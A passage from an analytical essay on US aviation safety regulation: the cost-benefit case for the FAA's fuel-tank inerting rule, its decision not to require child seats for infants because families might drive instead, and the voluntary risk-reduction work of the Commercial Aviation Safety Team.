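The total for all aircraft was 370 million hours, but cargo flights added less than $1 million to the benefits. To estimate the average loss from an explosion, the FAA assumed that 80 per cent of explosions would happen in flight and kill 142 people on average, and that the rest would happen on the ground and kill 14. At $5.5 million for each death prevented, plus the aircraft and other damage, this came to $696 million. The FAA then added $292 million because people fly less for a few months after a disaster.

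At a 7 per cent discount rate, the costs were $1,012 million in present value, which leaves a net loss of $355 million. The loss persists at lower rates. At 3 per cent, benefits and costs both rise and the net loss is $368 million. Without discounting, preventing 1.52 explosions at about $1 billion each is worth roughly $1.5 billion, and the equipment and its upkeep cost $2.2 billion.

The FAA tested three of its assumptions. The table shows the rule's net benefit in millions of dollars for each combination.

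| Discount rate | Value of one death prevented | SFAR 88 prevents 25% | SFAR 88 prevents 50% | SFAR 88 prevents 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $3 million | −308 | −543 | −777 |
| 7% | $5.5 million | −23 | −355 | −682 |
| 7% | $8 million | +230 | −184 | −598 |
| 3% | $3 million | −246 | −667 | −1,088 |
| 3% | $5.5 million | +149 | −368 | −992 |
| 3% | $8 million | +642 | −75 | −792 |

Only three of the 18 combinations favour the inerting rule, and all three assume that the earlier rule, SFAR 88, would prevent a quarter of explosions. The more explosions SFAR 88 prevented, the fewer inerting could prevent. The airlines' US trade association and Airbus both made this argument and asked the FAA to withdraw the inerting rule. The association proposed that SFAR 88 would prevent 90 per cent of explosions, and Airbus proposed 75 to 90 per cent.

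The FAA defended its 50 per cent figure by listing faults that manufacturers had missed in their SFAR 88 reviews. On the Airbus A320, a loose screw could fall into the electrical windings of a fuel pump. A Boeing 777 had flown for more than 30 days with an open hole between its centre tank and the wheel well, where hot brakes could have ignited the vapour. In 2006 a wing tank exploded on a parked Boeing 727 in Bangalore after a modification meant to prevent sparks had worn out. All but the Bangalore explosion were precursors, harmless events that share causes with a possible accident. They gave the FAA evidence about future explosions before more occurred, but not enough to establish whether the right figure was 50 or 70 per cent. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, reviewed the question and found 50 per cent reasonable.

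The assumed explosion rate, which is not in the table, could also have reversed the result. In 2005 the FAA assumed one explosion per 60 million flight hours, but it changed this to one per 100 million after airlines and manufacturers objected. With the old rate and no other changes, the benefits would have been about $1,095 million and the rule would have passed the cost-benefit test. Many airlines wanted one per 140 million, which would have cut the benefits to about $470 million. All these rates were based on the same three explosions, at Manila, New York and Bangkok. The disagreement was mainly over how many of the later, explosion-free hours to credit to the repairs made after Flight 800.

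### Why the FAA adopted the rule anyway

The FAA argued that an average is a poor guide to events this rare. If explosions happen at random and inerting would prevent 1.52 of them on average, there is about a 22 per cent chance that it would prevent none, 33 per cent that it would prevent one, 25 per cent two, and 20 per cent three or more. The rule would need to prevent about 2.3 average explosions to cover its costs. It would pay off if it prevented three, or perhaps two if they would have happened early or involved large aircraft.

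GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Aviation Administration* (2008), a short review of the inerting rule for Congress, puts the chance that the benefits would exceed the costs at 23 per cent and calls it "substantial". The FAA's own simulation gave a similar figure of 26 per cent.

A 26 per cent chance of a net gain is a weak argument on its own, since it leaves a 74 per cent chance of a net loss. The $657 million is already an average over every outcome, including those in which inerting prevents several disasters. To justify the rule, the FAA had to believe either that a rare catastrophe is worse than the dollar value assigned to it or that the calculation had left something out.

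The FAA wrote that its policy was to deal with a threat, especially a catastrophic one, once a practicable solution existed. It also feared that people would mistake an exploding airliner for a terrorist attack, as many did in 1996, and that the government might ground flights in response. It estimated the cost of such a reaction in an appendix but left it out of the main total because it considered the figure too speculative. President Clinton's executive order on regulation allowed for such judgements.

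Some of the FAA's other arguments were less careful. It called future explosions "virtually certain", but at its own rates the chance of at least one was 97 per cent with no new measures and only 84 per cent once SFAR 88 had halved the risk. It also said that preventing one explosion by 2012 on an aircraft carrying 190 people would repay the whole cost. But airlines would not start modifying existing aircraft until 2010, so few aircraft would have had the equipment by then.

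Europe's regulator was more cautious about requiring inerting. It favoured inerting on newly built aircraft but had not decided by 2008 whether existing ones needed it. The FAA's figures give only limited support for treating the two groups differently, since equipping existing passenger aircraft had a net loss of $167 million and equipping new ones had a net loss of $151 million.

### Why cargo aircraft were left out

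The FAA did not require airlines to modify existing cargo aircraft. It assumed that an explosion in flight would kill two people on a cargo aircraft and 142 on a passenger aircraft. Preventing an average cargo explosion was worth $77 million, about a ninth of the passenger figure excluding lost travel. Cargo airlines added that their tanks were less likely to be flammable because they flew mostly at night and seldom ran the air conditioning before take-off. FedEx argued that money for safety is limited and should go where it does the most good.

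The NTSB, Europe's regulator and several pilots' unions objected to the exclusion of cargo aircraft. They noted that these aircraft fly over crowded cities and are often older, with more worn wiring. One union coalition argued that the value of a pilot's life should not depend on what the aircraft was carrying. The FAA replied that it had asked for data on the risks and costs for cargo aircraft and had received none. The same dispute arose again three years later over the fatigue rule.

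The FAA did require inerting on newly built cargo aircraft, and it banned airlines from switching off the system when they converted a passenger aircraft to carry freight. It called both measures cost-effective. Yet by its own totals, inerting the 88 new cargo aircraft would cost $37 million and bring less than $1 million in benefits, a far worse ratio than for passenger aircraft. The FAA had other reasons for the requirement, such as having one design standard for every new airliner and avoiding another terrorism scare, but it was not cost-effective by these figures. Modifying the older cargo fleet would probably also have cost far more than the benefits justified.

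### Missing technology or the benefit-cost test?

The two causes are hard to separate because inerting already existed, but airlines lacked a system that was light, reliable and cheap enough to pass the benefit-cost test. The Air Force's C-5 and C-17 transports already had inerting. About half a century earlier, B-47 bombers had used gas from crushed dry ice, and Defense Daily's *Hunt for ignition sources does not eliminate dangerous vapors* quotes an advocate who thought such a system might have prevented later accidents. The 1998 group considered dry ice but rejected it, noting that the military had abandoned it because of technical problems.

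Until 2004, the technology was probably the larger obstacle. The 1998 group learned that military systems ran for less than 200 hours between failures, and the 2001 group found that most existing aircraft had no room for a full on-board system. Requiring one in 1998 would have been very expensive and might not have worked. The benefit-cost test may even have helped by giving the FAA a reason to look for something cheaper.

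Supplying nitrogen at airports may be an exception. In 1998 its estimated cost was $3 billion to $4 billion, or 1.5 to 2 times the $2 billion cost of the explosions it might prevent. The rule that the FAA adopted ten years later had a ratio of cost to benefit of 1.5. But the 1998 estimate was made quickly. The 2001 group put the cost at over $10 billion, and by then SFAR 88 had reduced the expected benefit.

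The FAA can also be blamed for starting the research late. Inerting became affordable because of tests of how much oxygen a tank could safely contain, which required no new invention. The FAA had proposed inerting in 1974 but only began these tests in 1997, after the crash of Flight 800 had killed 230 people. Dropping the proposal because of its cost may have removed the reason to ask whether a cheaper standard would be enough. If so, the benefit-cost test contributed to the delay long before the crash.

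Technology explains little of the delay after February 2004. The FAA took 21 months to publish a proposal and another 32 to make it final, a total of 53 months compared with the 36 in its own "optimal" schedule. During that time it revised its estimates of the accident rate, the price of fuel, the cost of the equipment and the value of a prevented death, mostly in response to comments on its economic analysis. The dispute over costs and benefits could account for much of the extra 17 months, although other federal rules also run late.

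The longest wait came after the rule was issued. Manufacturers had two years to design the equipment, and airlines had until 2017 to install it, mostly during the major overhauls each aircraft has about every eight years. Relatives of the Flight 800 victims asked for earlier deadlines. The FAA refused because taking aircraft out of service early would cost more and rushed designs might contain errors. New aircraft got protection sooner. Boeing had FAA approval for a system on the 747 by August 2005 and on the 737 by December 2006, and planned to install inerting on all its new aircraft.

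### The forecast since 2008

The FAA's model placed the first three explosions in 2012, 2019 and 2026. The FAA calculated these dates as if neither SFAR 88 nor the inerting rule existed, and warned against taking them literally. Apparently, no US airliner has had a fatal fuel-tank explosion since Flight 800.

The absence of explosions fits both the FAA's view and the airlines', and favours the airlines' only slightly, so it does not show that the FAA exaggerated. With both rules in force, the FAA's model predicted only about 0.3 explosions on passenger aircraft that did not yet have inerting, which gives about a 74 per cent chance of seeing none. If SFAR 88 was 90 per cent effective, as the airlines believed, the chance was about 94 per cent.

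The absence of explosions is stronger evidence that something changed than that inerting was responsible. With no new measures, the model implies only about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all three explosions it predicts by the end of 2026. If SFAR 88 were the only new measure and were 50 per cent effective, the chance would be about 22 per cent. Explosions are too rare to show how much of the improvement came from inerting, but records of ignition sources found in inerted tanks might.

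## Was the FAA right not to require child seats for infants?

The FAA was probably right not to make families buy a seat for every infant, although its estimates of how many deaths such a rule would cause are shaky. This case is the hardest test of the charge of tombstone regulation because it seems to fit so well. Infants have died in crashes they could have survived, most parents already own a car seat, and the NTSB first asked the FAA to require child seats in 1990. The FAA agrees that an infant is safer in a car seat than on a lap. It refused to require one because it expected some families to drive rather than buy another seat, and more people to die on the roads than the rule would save in the air.

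### The lap-child exemption

Airline passengers in the United States must have their own seat and belt from the age of two. A younger child may sit on an adult's lap, usually for free, and is known as a lap child. According to the NTSB staff paper *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004), the practice began in the mid-1920s because aircraft seats could not secure an infant. By the mid-1980s every state required young children to ride in safety seats in cars. Some parents therefore strap their baby into a car seat for the drive to the airport, check the seat as baggage and hold the baby during the flight.

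No adult can hold on to a child in a serious crash. In FAA simulations described at an NTSB forum, the child slides forward into the seat in front and the adult's body folds on top of the child (Rosenkrans, 2011, *Collective Wisdom*).

The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) lists three infants whom a child seat would have saved on US airliners between late 1979 and August 2011. They died at Denver in 1987, Sioux City in 1989 and Charlotte in 1994. At Charlotte, everyone in the last five rows survived except a lap child whose mother lost hold of her on impact. Survival also depended heavily on chance. At Denver, one lap child died after hitting a bulkhead, while another, six weeks old, was the only person on board who was not injured.

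The best-known case is Sioux City. An engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and cut all the hydraulic lines, so the crew could steer only by varying engine thrust. The aircraft cartwheeled on landing, and 111 of the 296 people on board died. Parents kept hold of two of the four lap children. A passenger went back into the burning cabin and rescued a third, and the fourth died from smoke. *Child Safety in Commercial Airplanes* (Freedman, Smith and Hansen, 1997), a memo by White House policy staff, reports that one of the children was found in an overhead bin 15 rows from where the child had been sitting.

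### From Sioux City to the 2005 withdrawal

In May 1990 the NTSB asked the FAA to require child seats for all infants and small children during take-off, landing and turbulence. It repeated the request in 1995, after the crash at Charlotte. In February 1997 a White House commission on aviation safety, headed by Vice President Al Gore, recommended the same thing in almost the same words.

The FAA responded a year later with a request for information, *Child Restraint Systems* (1998). The agency had found that rear-facing car seats worked well in aircraft, but that six of the eight forward-facing models it tested let a dummy's head strike hard enough to risk serious injury. Fewer than a fifth of airline seats had belts anchored where they could hold a forward-facing model properly. These problems made a rule requiring child seats less valuable, but the FAA still considered any approved seat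 better than holding a child on a lap.

FAA staff drafted a proposed rule, but in January 2004 the agency told the NTSB that it would not go ahead and would run an education campaign instead, according to the NTSB's *Disposition of Safety Recommendation A-95-51* (2004). The FAA formally withdrew the rulemaking in August 2005 in *Child Restraint Systems* (2005). Most of the roughly 150 people and groups who had commented wanted a requirement, but the FAA said none had supplied data showing that one would not increase deaths overall. The NTSB closed its request in 2006, rating the FAA's response unacceptable. It asked again in 2010 and closed that request in 2013.

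This case is an exception to the claim that deaths trigger rules. Three infants died in widely reported crashes and a presidential commission backed requiring child seats, but the FAA did not require them.

### Three premises

The FAA's argument starts with ticket prices. The average group travelling with an infant includes 2.2 other people, so buying the infant a seat raises the group's fares by about 45 per cent. A parent travelling alone with a baby would pay twice as much.

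The second premise is that some of these families would drive. Congress ordered a study of the question in 1994, and the Department of Transportation reported in 1995. According to Freedman and colleagues, the department expected that, if families had to pay full fare, 27 per cent would still fly, 53 per cent stay at home and 20 per cent travel another way.

The third premise is that driving is deadlier than flying. The FAA's 2011 figures imply roughly one extra death for every 157,000 family trips made by car instead of by plane. The added risk to any one family is tiny, but it is much larger than the benefit of a child seat on a single flight.

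The 1995 study estimated that requiring child seats would save about five infants over ten years but cause a net increase of 82 deaths. Critics challenged the fares it assumed and the share of families it expected to switch to driving. In 1999 the department completed a second study, which changed two other assumptions. It assumed that families would cancel distant trips or choose somewhere closer, rather than drive as far as they would have flown. It also took into account that an extra fare raises the cost of a trip proportionally more for small families, so each car would carry fewer people. Both changes reduced the expected road deaths, but the department still found a net loss of life.

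| Estimate | Infants saved in ten years | Share of families switching | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation, 1995 | About 5 | 20% | 82 more deaths in ten years |
| Department of Transportation, 1999 | Not restated by the FAA | Shorter trips, smaller families | More deaths, but fewer than in 1995 |
| Newman and colleagues, 2003 | About 4 | Not estimated | More deaths if over 5.4% switch |
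| FAA, 2011 | About 1 | 14% | 72 more deaths in ten years |

The FAA has sometimes described these results carelessly. Most of the extra deaths would be among parents, older children and other road users, so the evidence for an increase in total deaths is much stronger than the evidence for an increase in infant deaths. In 2010 an FAA official told the NTSB forum that at least 60 children under two would die on the roads in ten years, but a year later the agency's total for people of all ages was 72, in cars carrying an average of 3.2 people. The 1995 study also found that if airlines charged a fifth of the full fare, there would be no net increase in infant deaths but almost 13 more deaths among everyone else.

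### How the diversion rate changes the result

Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003) calculated the break-even diversion rate in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, published in the *Archives of Pediatrics & Adolescent Medicine*. This rate is the share of families switching to cars at which extra deaths on the road would equal the deaths prevented in the air. They did not try to predict how many families would drive.

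Their inputs can be followed step by step. For every million times a passenger boarded a US airliner between 1982 and 2001, about 0.277 people died, and 30 per cent of deaths were in crashes that somebody survived. The researchers assumed that in such a crash an infant in a child seat has half the average passenger's risk, and an infant on a lap has 1.25 times that risk. Seats would therefore prevent

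0.277 × 0.30 × (1.25 − 0.50) = 0.062 deaths per million infant boardings.

A family that drives covers an extra 300 miles for each flight it gives up. At the national rate of 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, adjusted upwards for a fuller car and downwards for sober parents on good roads, this causes about 1.98 deaths per million flights replaced. The three people in the family also avoid the risk of flying, which is 0.83 deaths per million, so the net increase is about 1.15. If d is the share of families that switch, the change in deaths per million infant boardings is

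1.15 × d − 0.062

which is zero when d is 5.4 per cent. In other words, one family that switches to driving cancels out the benefit of child seats for 18 or 19 families that keep flying.

The table applies these inputs to ten years of travel, with 6.5 million infant boardings a year. The last column shows the results without the assumption that parents drive more safely than average.

| Families switching to cars | Change in deaths, careful drivers | Change in deaths, average drivers |
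|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | −4 |
| 2% | −3 | +4 |
| 5% | About 0 | +15 |
| 10% | +3 | +34 |
| 14% | +6 | +50 |
| 20% | +11 | +73 |

The bottom right figure is close to the 82 deaths in the 1995 study, which also had 20 per cent of families switching. Most of the difference between 11 deaths and 73 comes from how safely parents drive, which both sides have discussed much less than fares.

The benefit in the air is also uncertain, because the researchers had to use some figures from car crashes. Depending on how effective they are, child seats could save between one infant every 20 years and 1.6 a year. At the top of that range, the break-even rate would rise to about 22 per cent, although Newman and colleagues thought a rate above 15 per cent unlikely.

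The FAA's case gets stronger as flying gets safer. If the death rate in the air fell to a tenth of the one in the example and nothing else changed, the break-even rate would fall from 5.4 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. The FAA calculated in 2011 that the death rate had fallen much further than that since the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### $1.3 billion for each death prevented

Newman and colleagues also estimated what a rule would cost per death prevented if no family switched to driving. Infants made about 2.6 million round trips a year, and seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year. Families would therefore have to buy seats for about 6.4 million round trips to prevent one death, at a cost of $1.3 billion if each trip cost $200.

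At the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million for each death prevented, an infant seat would be worth about $2.20 per round trip. If the seat cost $200, it would return about one cent in benefits for each dollar of cost, compared with about 65 cents for the fuel-tank rule, which the FAA adopted despite a net loss.

The comparison somewhat overstates the cost of requiring child seats. When a family pays for a place that would otherwise have been empty, most of the money moves from the parents to the airline, and society loses little. But supplying and checking the child seats would also cost money. Newman and colleagues concluded that even if the tickets were free, those other costs would have to stay below $1 per round trip for the requirement to be as cost-effective as other ways of preventing injuries.

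This is a better argument than diversion because it does not require guessing how many families would drive. It is also harder for a public agency to make, because telling parents that their baby's safety is not worth $200 is harder than saying that a rule would lead to more deaths. Bishai (2003) wrote in *Hearts and Minds and Child Restraints in Airplanes*, an editorial published with the study, that mandatory seats would be the most expensive life-saving measure on record.

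### What would airlines charge?

The NTSB's first objection was that airlines would not charge full fare for infants. If a family drove instead of flying, the airline would lose the parents' fares too, so it had good reason to offer a discount. An executive of the airlines' trade association had made this point to Congress in 1990. In July 1997 American Airlines began selling seats for infants at half the accompanying adult's fare, and four large competitors soon did the same.

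Discounts on infant seats weaken the FAA's argument but don't defeat it. The 1995 study still found a net increase of 17 deaths if infants paid a quarter of the full fare. Airlines also offered these discounts when parents could refuse them and hold the infant on their lap for free. Bishai pointed out that airlines can't charge for an infant's seat while that free alternative exists, and a requirement would remove it. One of the bills before Congress in 1997 tried to address this by capping a young child's fare at the lowest price anyone else on the flight had paid.

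A cheaper option was to let parents use empty seats. Apogee Research, which studied the question for the FAA in 1993, estimated that airlines could achieve 95 per cent of the safety gain by keeping the seat next to an infant's parent free until the aircraft was full. Parents would bring their own car seat and pay nothing extra, so they would have no new reason to drive. Newman and colleagues favoured this approach, as did Bishai. It would help fewer infants now than in 1993 if flights are fuller. Airlines filled 73 per cent of their seats in 2003 and 83 per cent by the time of the FAA's 2011 paper. The FAA is still easier to criticise for passing over this option than for rejecting a mandate.

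### Would families really drive?

Nobody has measured how many families would switch to driving. In 2011 the FAA assumed that a third would do so on trips of under 500 miles, falling to 5 per cent on trips of 1,000 to 1,500 miles. It based these rates largely on the share of all travellers who already drive such distances. But people who fly 400 miles with a baby have already chosen not to drive, perhaps for good reasons. In a 1990s study commissioned by the flight attendants' union, Darryl Jenkins made a related criticism of the FAA's earlier work. He argued that the FAA had used figures for how many people stop flying when fares rise, which don't show how many of them drive instead.

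The 2011 estimate also contains a mistake. The FAA multiplied the road death rate by 0.53, which it attributed to Newman and colleagues as an adjustment for careful family drivers. In their paper, 0.53 is the adjustment for driving on rural interstate highways, an adjustment the FAA had already made. Using their combined adjustment of 0.42 for drivers' age and sobriety instead would reduce the FAA's estimate of 72 deaths to about 57. This doesn't change the conclusion, since the FAA expected the rule to save only one infant over the same period. In its model, the rule would do net harm if 0.2 per cent of families switched from flying to driving.

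In 2004 the NTSB's staff examined years when air travel fell sharply, including 2001 and 2002, after the September 11 attacks, to see whether road deaths rose when people flew less. Passenger numbers dropped by 8.3 per cent between 2000 and 2002 and people drove more, yet deaths of children under five in vehicles fell from 539 to 472. The staff concluded that diversion from flying had no clear link to deaths on the road.

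The test was too weak to detect the effect predicted by the 1995 study, which was about eight extra deaths a year among travellers of all ages. Deaths of young children alone fell by 67 in two years for other reasons, and the staff themselves credited better use of child seats in cars. An effect of the predicted size could easily have occurred without showing up in the totals. People who avoided flying because of terrorism may also have behaved differently from parents facing a higher fare.

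### Turbulence and fairness

Most of the estimates focus on deaths, but turbulence is a more common danger than a crash. In 1990 an infant suffered a skull fracture when a DC-10 hit turbulence near Puerto Rico, and nobody else on board was hurt. In 2017 turbulence threw a lap child several rows from her mother, but the child was unhurt. Newman and colleagues left turbulence injuries out of their calculation.

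Including injuries would probably not help the case for a rule, because car crashes cause so many more of them. The 1995 study estimated that child seats would prevent two major and four minor injuries in ten years. In 2011, the FAA estimated that diversion would cause about 1,400 serious injuries on the road over ten years. That figure depends on the same doubtful diversion rates, but even if it were 100 times too high, diversion would still cause more injuries than the seats would prevent.

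The fairness objection, which does not depend on numbers, is that an infant cannot choose to fly unrestrained and the rules give every other passenger a belt. The NTSB staff wrote that exempting children under two was no different in principle from exempting passengers over 80. They also noted that passengers must stow a bag as heavy as a baby because it might hit somebody.

Bishai answered that the children whose families drive instead are just as real. Newspapers print the names and photographs of infants who die in air crashes, but no investigator at the scene of a road accident can tell that the family would have flown if the tickets had been $100 cheaper. He linked the dispute to the "rule of rescue", people's preference for saving someone they can identify over saving a larger number they cannot. The infants in cars did not choose how to travel either. Fairness is a good reason to help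 parents use child seats when they fly, but it cannot justify a rule that puts other children at greater risk.

### The debate since the door-plug blowout

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Three lap children were on board. Their carers were at least five rows from the hole and managed to hold on to them. In the confusion, one mother told a flight attendant she thought her son had gone out of the aircraft, according to interview transcripts reported by CNN (2025).

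Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, urged parents to buy seats for children under two, according to CBS News. The president of the flight attendants' union supported this advice, Good Morning America reported. The union had backed a legal requirement in the 1990s. *Restraint use on aircraft*, a 2001 policy statement from the American Academy of Pediatrics, also backed one. But Newman and his co-authors, who also worked in paediatrics, criticised the academy for dismissing the risk of diversion.

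The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), its report on the accident, criticises the FAA for relying on voluntary use of child seats, which leaves infants less safe than adults wearing belts. The board repeated three requests from 2021, all milder than a requirement, though CNN reported that it had again called for one. Two asked the FAA to study why carers do or don't use child seats and then to act on the findings, and the third asked airline associations to promote the seats.

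The FAA told CNN that it was still concerned about families driving instead of flying. The airlines' trade association did not say whether it supported a rule. Anthony Brickhouse, a crash investigator, accused the FAA of putting money ahead of safety and found it frustrating that "we need to get tragedy to get change". But the financial motive is unclear, because under a mandate airlines would sell more infant seats but might lose the fares of some whole families who chose to drive. The FAA's 2011 forecast already allowed for one preventable infant death every 10 to 15 years, so a death in the blowout would not have refuted its argument.

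The exemption was still in force in September 2026, when the blogger Jeff Kaufman praised it as thoughtful rulemaking in *Allow Carriers on Planes* (Kaufman, 2026). He wanted the FAA to apply the same reasoning to baby carriers worn on the body, which parents may not use during take-off and landing.

The FAA has chosen to persuade parents to use child seats rather than require them, but this approach has had little scrutiny. The agency's website now carries videos telling parents that their arms cannot hold a child securely in turbulence, according to Safe Ride News' *FAA Updates Webpage on Flying with Children* (2025). In 2010 the agency had no figures on how many infants flew in child seats, and in 2021 the NTSB found that the FAA had never evaluated its campaign. Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia have since surveyed 786 parents and carers about their use of child seats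 on aircraft. The FAA could have started collecting such data in the 1990s, when it first chose education over a rule.

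## How does the Commercial Aviation Safety Team reduce risk without new rules?

In the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions choose safety measures together and carry them out voluntarily. These measures do not have to go through rulemaking or its benefit-cost test. The FAA says CAST's work, along with other changes, cut fatality risk by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. CAST probably deserves part of the credit, but nobody has shown how much, and its best-known measure became a binding rule.

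### A goal set after a run of crashes

US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997, in which 841 people died. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST's work, wrote in AeroSafety World (2007) that the public was losing confidence in air travel.

Forecasts of more crashes added to the alarm. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) noted that the fatal accident rate had dropped sharply between 1950 and 1970 but then stayed level for two decades. Unless the rate fell, more traffic would mean more crashes. Boeing projected that by 2015 an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week. In a 2000 audit for the House Subcommittee on Aviation, GAO estimated that fatal accidents in US commercial aviation would rise from six a year in the mid-1990s to nine by 2007.

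In February 1997 the commission called for government and industry to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years. That would mean about two fatal accidents in 2007 instead of nine. The commission wanted government to work more closely with industry and write fewer detailed rules. It also warned that accidents had become so rare that safety improvements could be hard to justify by benefit-cost analysis, and said that cost alone should never decide whether to make them.

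The FAA and industry formed CAST later that year, and each side supplies one chair. Every member organisation sends senior officials who can commit it to specific actions. Members speak in confidence, and CAST cannot share sensitive data without the owner's consent. The main American programme for preventing accidents before they happen began in response to 841 deaths, which fits the weaker version of the trigger claim.

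### From accident reports to a safety plan

CAST started with the three types of accident that killed the most people. One was controlled flight into terrain, in which the crew of a working aircraft fly it into the ground without realising the danger. The others were loss of control in flight and accidents during approach and landing. The team on controlled flight into terrain went first and set the method for the rest:

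1. Analysts took ten well-documented accidents from several countries and wrote out each one as a chain of events.
2. They identified what had gone wrong at each point, including problems that the original investigators had not mentioned.
3. They listed 106 measures that might have broken one of the chains and estimated how effective each would have been.
4. A second team judged whether each measure was feasible. It considered the technology, the money, the time needed, the effect on normal operations, public acceptance and whether the measure would require a lengthy regulatory process.
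5. CAST combined the strongest measures into eight projects, called safety enhancements. Each had a plan stating who would do what, when and at what cost.
6. A permanent data group, which CAST added later, tracked the work and estimated its effect.

Ten accidents are a small sample, so the team compared its conclusions with those of larger studies. The Flight Safety Foundation had already examined more than 250 accidents and incidents of this type, and GAO found that the team's recommendations were similar to those of earlier studies. Later teams considered many more measures than CAST adopted, according to figures in AeroSafety World.

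| Accident type | Measures considered | Resulting projects |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled flight into terrain | 106 | 8 |
| Approach and landing | 192 | 5 |
| Loss of control in flight | 292 | 11 |
| Turbulence | 30 | 4 |
| Aircraft or vehicles wrongly on a runway | 22 | 7 |

To rank the projects, the data group gave each past accident a severity score and estimated how far each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. In simplified form, the calculation is

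share of risk removed = Σ(s × e × a) ÷ Σs

where s is the severity of an accident, e is the probability that the measure would have prevented it and a is the share of aircraft with the measure in place.

Suppose the record contains three accidents. A crash into a mountain and a loss of control each killed everyone on board, so each has a severity of 1. A runway overrun killed a tenth of those on board, so its severity is 0.1. Suppose also that a warning device would have had a 95 per cent chance of preventing the mountain crash, and that 80 per cent of aircraft carry it. The device then removes 0.76 (0.95 × 0.8) of the total severity of 2.1, or about 36 per cent of the risk. The example is invented, but it shows why CAST put measures against the deadliest accidents first.

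CAST also compares costs and benefits, but without public comment or White House review. It estimated that its plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years. The plan would cut the average cost of accidents from $90 to $32 per flight, saving more than $670 million a year. CAST left out proposals that would have cost a lot and added little safety.

### Terrain warnings became a rule

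The low-altitude warning device that the FAA required in 1974 alerted pilots only when they were about to hit the ground. In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 with such a device hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people, because the warning came too late for the crew to climb clear.

A newer device, the terrain awareness and warning system, compares the aircraft's position with a digital map and can warn of a mountain well ahead. It became more practical in January 1997, when the US military released its worldwide terrain data for civilian use. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) cites two government studies that found the newer device could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of the accidents they examined from between 1985 and 1995.

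Airlines started installing terrain awareness and warning systems before they had to. By the end of 1999 they had equipped about 4,000 aircraft already in service, according to GAO. The FAA issued the final rule in March 2000 and gave owners of existing aircraft until March 2005 to comply. Soon after the rule came out, FlightGlobal reported that Honeywell, the first manufacturer, had orders for almost 11,000 units.

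This example shows voluntary action moving faster than a rule, but it is weak evidence of what voluntary action can achieve without one. SKYbrary's *SE001* (2022), an online reference page on CAST's first safety enhancement, lists the FAA's rule as the completed result. The FAA had proposed the rule in August 1998, three months before CAST received its analysts' report. By then the NTSB and the White House commission had recommended the equipment. CAST made it a priority and worked on the procedures for using it, but airlines would probably have had to install it anyway. Some may have bought it early because they expected a mandate.

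The rule also applied to operators that had not volunteered, covering turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats, including company jets. NBAA (2000), the trade association for business aviation, complained that the FAA had ignored its members' excellent safety record. The FAA had already rejected this argument because private and company aircraft had far too many of these accidents. The FAA allowed simpler equipment on smaller aircraft and exempted parachute flights after their operators submitted about half the comments on the proposal.

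Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, told CAST that no US-registered aircraft with the device had yet had an accident of this kind. Large US airliners had six such accidents between 1988 and 1997, and at that rate there was about an even chance of seeing none in the 14 months that had passed since the deadline. The record is more impressive than this calculation suggests, because thousands of aircraft had carried the device for years before the deadline.

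### Data from flights that landed safely

CAST's original method became less useful as it succeeded, because there were fewer crashes to study. "The sample is so small, you won't have effective data sampling," Hank Krakowski, a United Airlines executive and former CAST co-chair, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007). Crash reports are also of little use for finding new hazards. GAO warned in 2000 that the causes of past accidents might not predict future ones, especially as airports became more crowded.

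One way is to count precursors instead of accidents. A team working on engines that break apart and throw out fragments had only two fatal accidents to study from a ten-year period. But serious failures of this kind happened about 1.5 times a year, mainly because of cracked engine disks. The team therefore decided to track both the failures and the cracks that inspectors found, which it expected in about one of every 25,000 inspections. Even with this data, GAO thought it could take two to five years to judge whether better inspections were working.

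In about 2008, the FAA and industry began pooling such evidence on a larger scale in a system called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). It combines government data with information that airlines volunteer, such as flight-recorder data from routine flights and employees' reports of mistakes. An event that happens once a year at one airline may look like bad luck, but the same event at 20 airlines suggests a common cause. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) says the data came from operators responsible for 99 per cent of US commercial airline operations. The participants included 46 scheduled airlines and 63 business operators.

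ASIAS also found that pilots were reporting terrain warnings that seemed wrong or too cautious, and were starting to take the warnings less seriously. Analysts worked out what triggered the alerts when the aircraft was in no danger. CAST then adopted two safety enhancements to reduce these alerts, and pilots reported fewer of them. This was proactive safety in the strict sense, because it corrected a weakness before a crew ignored a genuine warning and crashed.

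Crash analysis still accounts for much of CAST's work. By 2018 its members had adopted more than 100 safety enhancements, but only the latest 22 came from ASIAS data. Some earlier teams had also used incidents, beginning with the team on runway collisions.

### Why airlines share their mistakes

The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security explained why companies and their staff might withhold safety information. Sharing it could reveal trade secrets, lead to job losses or lawsuits, or help the FAA punish the person who reported it. Congress had recently passed a law to protect some voluntarily supplied safety data from public disclosure, and the commission urged the FAA to implement it quickly.

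In the late 1990s the FAA began setting up programmes in which employees could report honest mistakes without punishment. It still takes legal action over reckless behaviour and flagrant violations. In 2017 an airline crew reported that they had mistakenly landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower because the taxiway lights were the only ones they could see. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the airport could fix them before another crew made the same mistake. The pilots might not have reported the landing if they had expected to lose their licences.

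Airlines also have a selfish reason to take part, because each learns about hazards its competitors have found. Safety staff meet twice a year at an event called InfoShare to compare problems and solutions. Attendance had grown from a handful of operators to more than 800 people by 2018.

### What fell by 83 per cent?

Several figures for the improvement are in circulation, and they measure different things.

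| Measure | Fall | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes | 65% | Decade to 2007 | Arkansas Democrat-Gazette |
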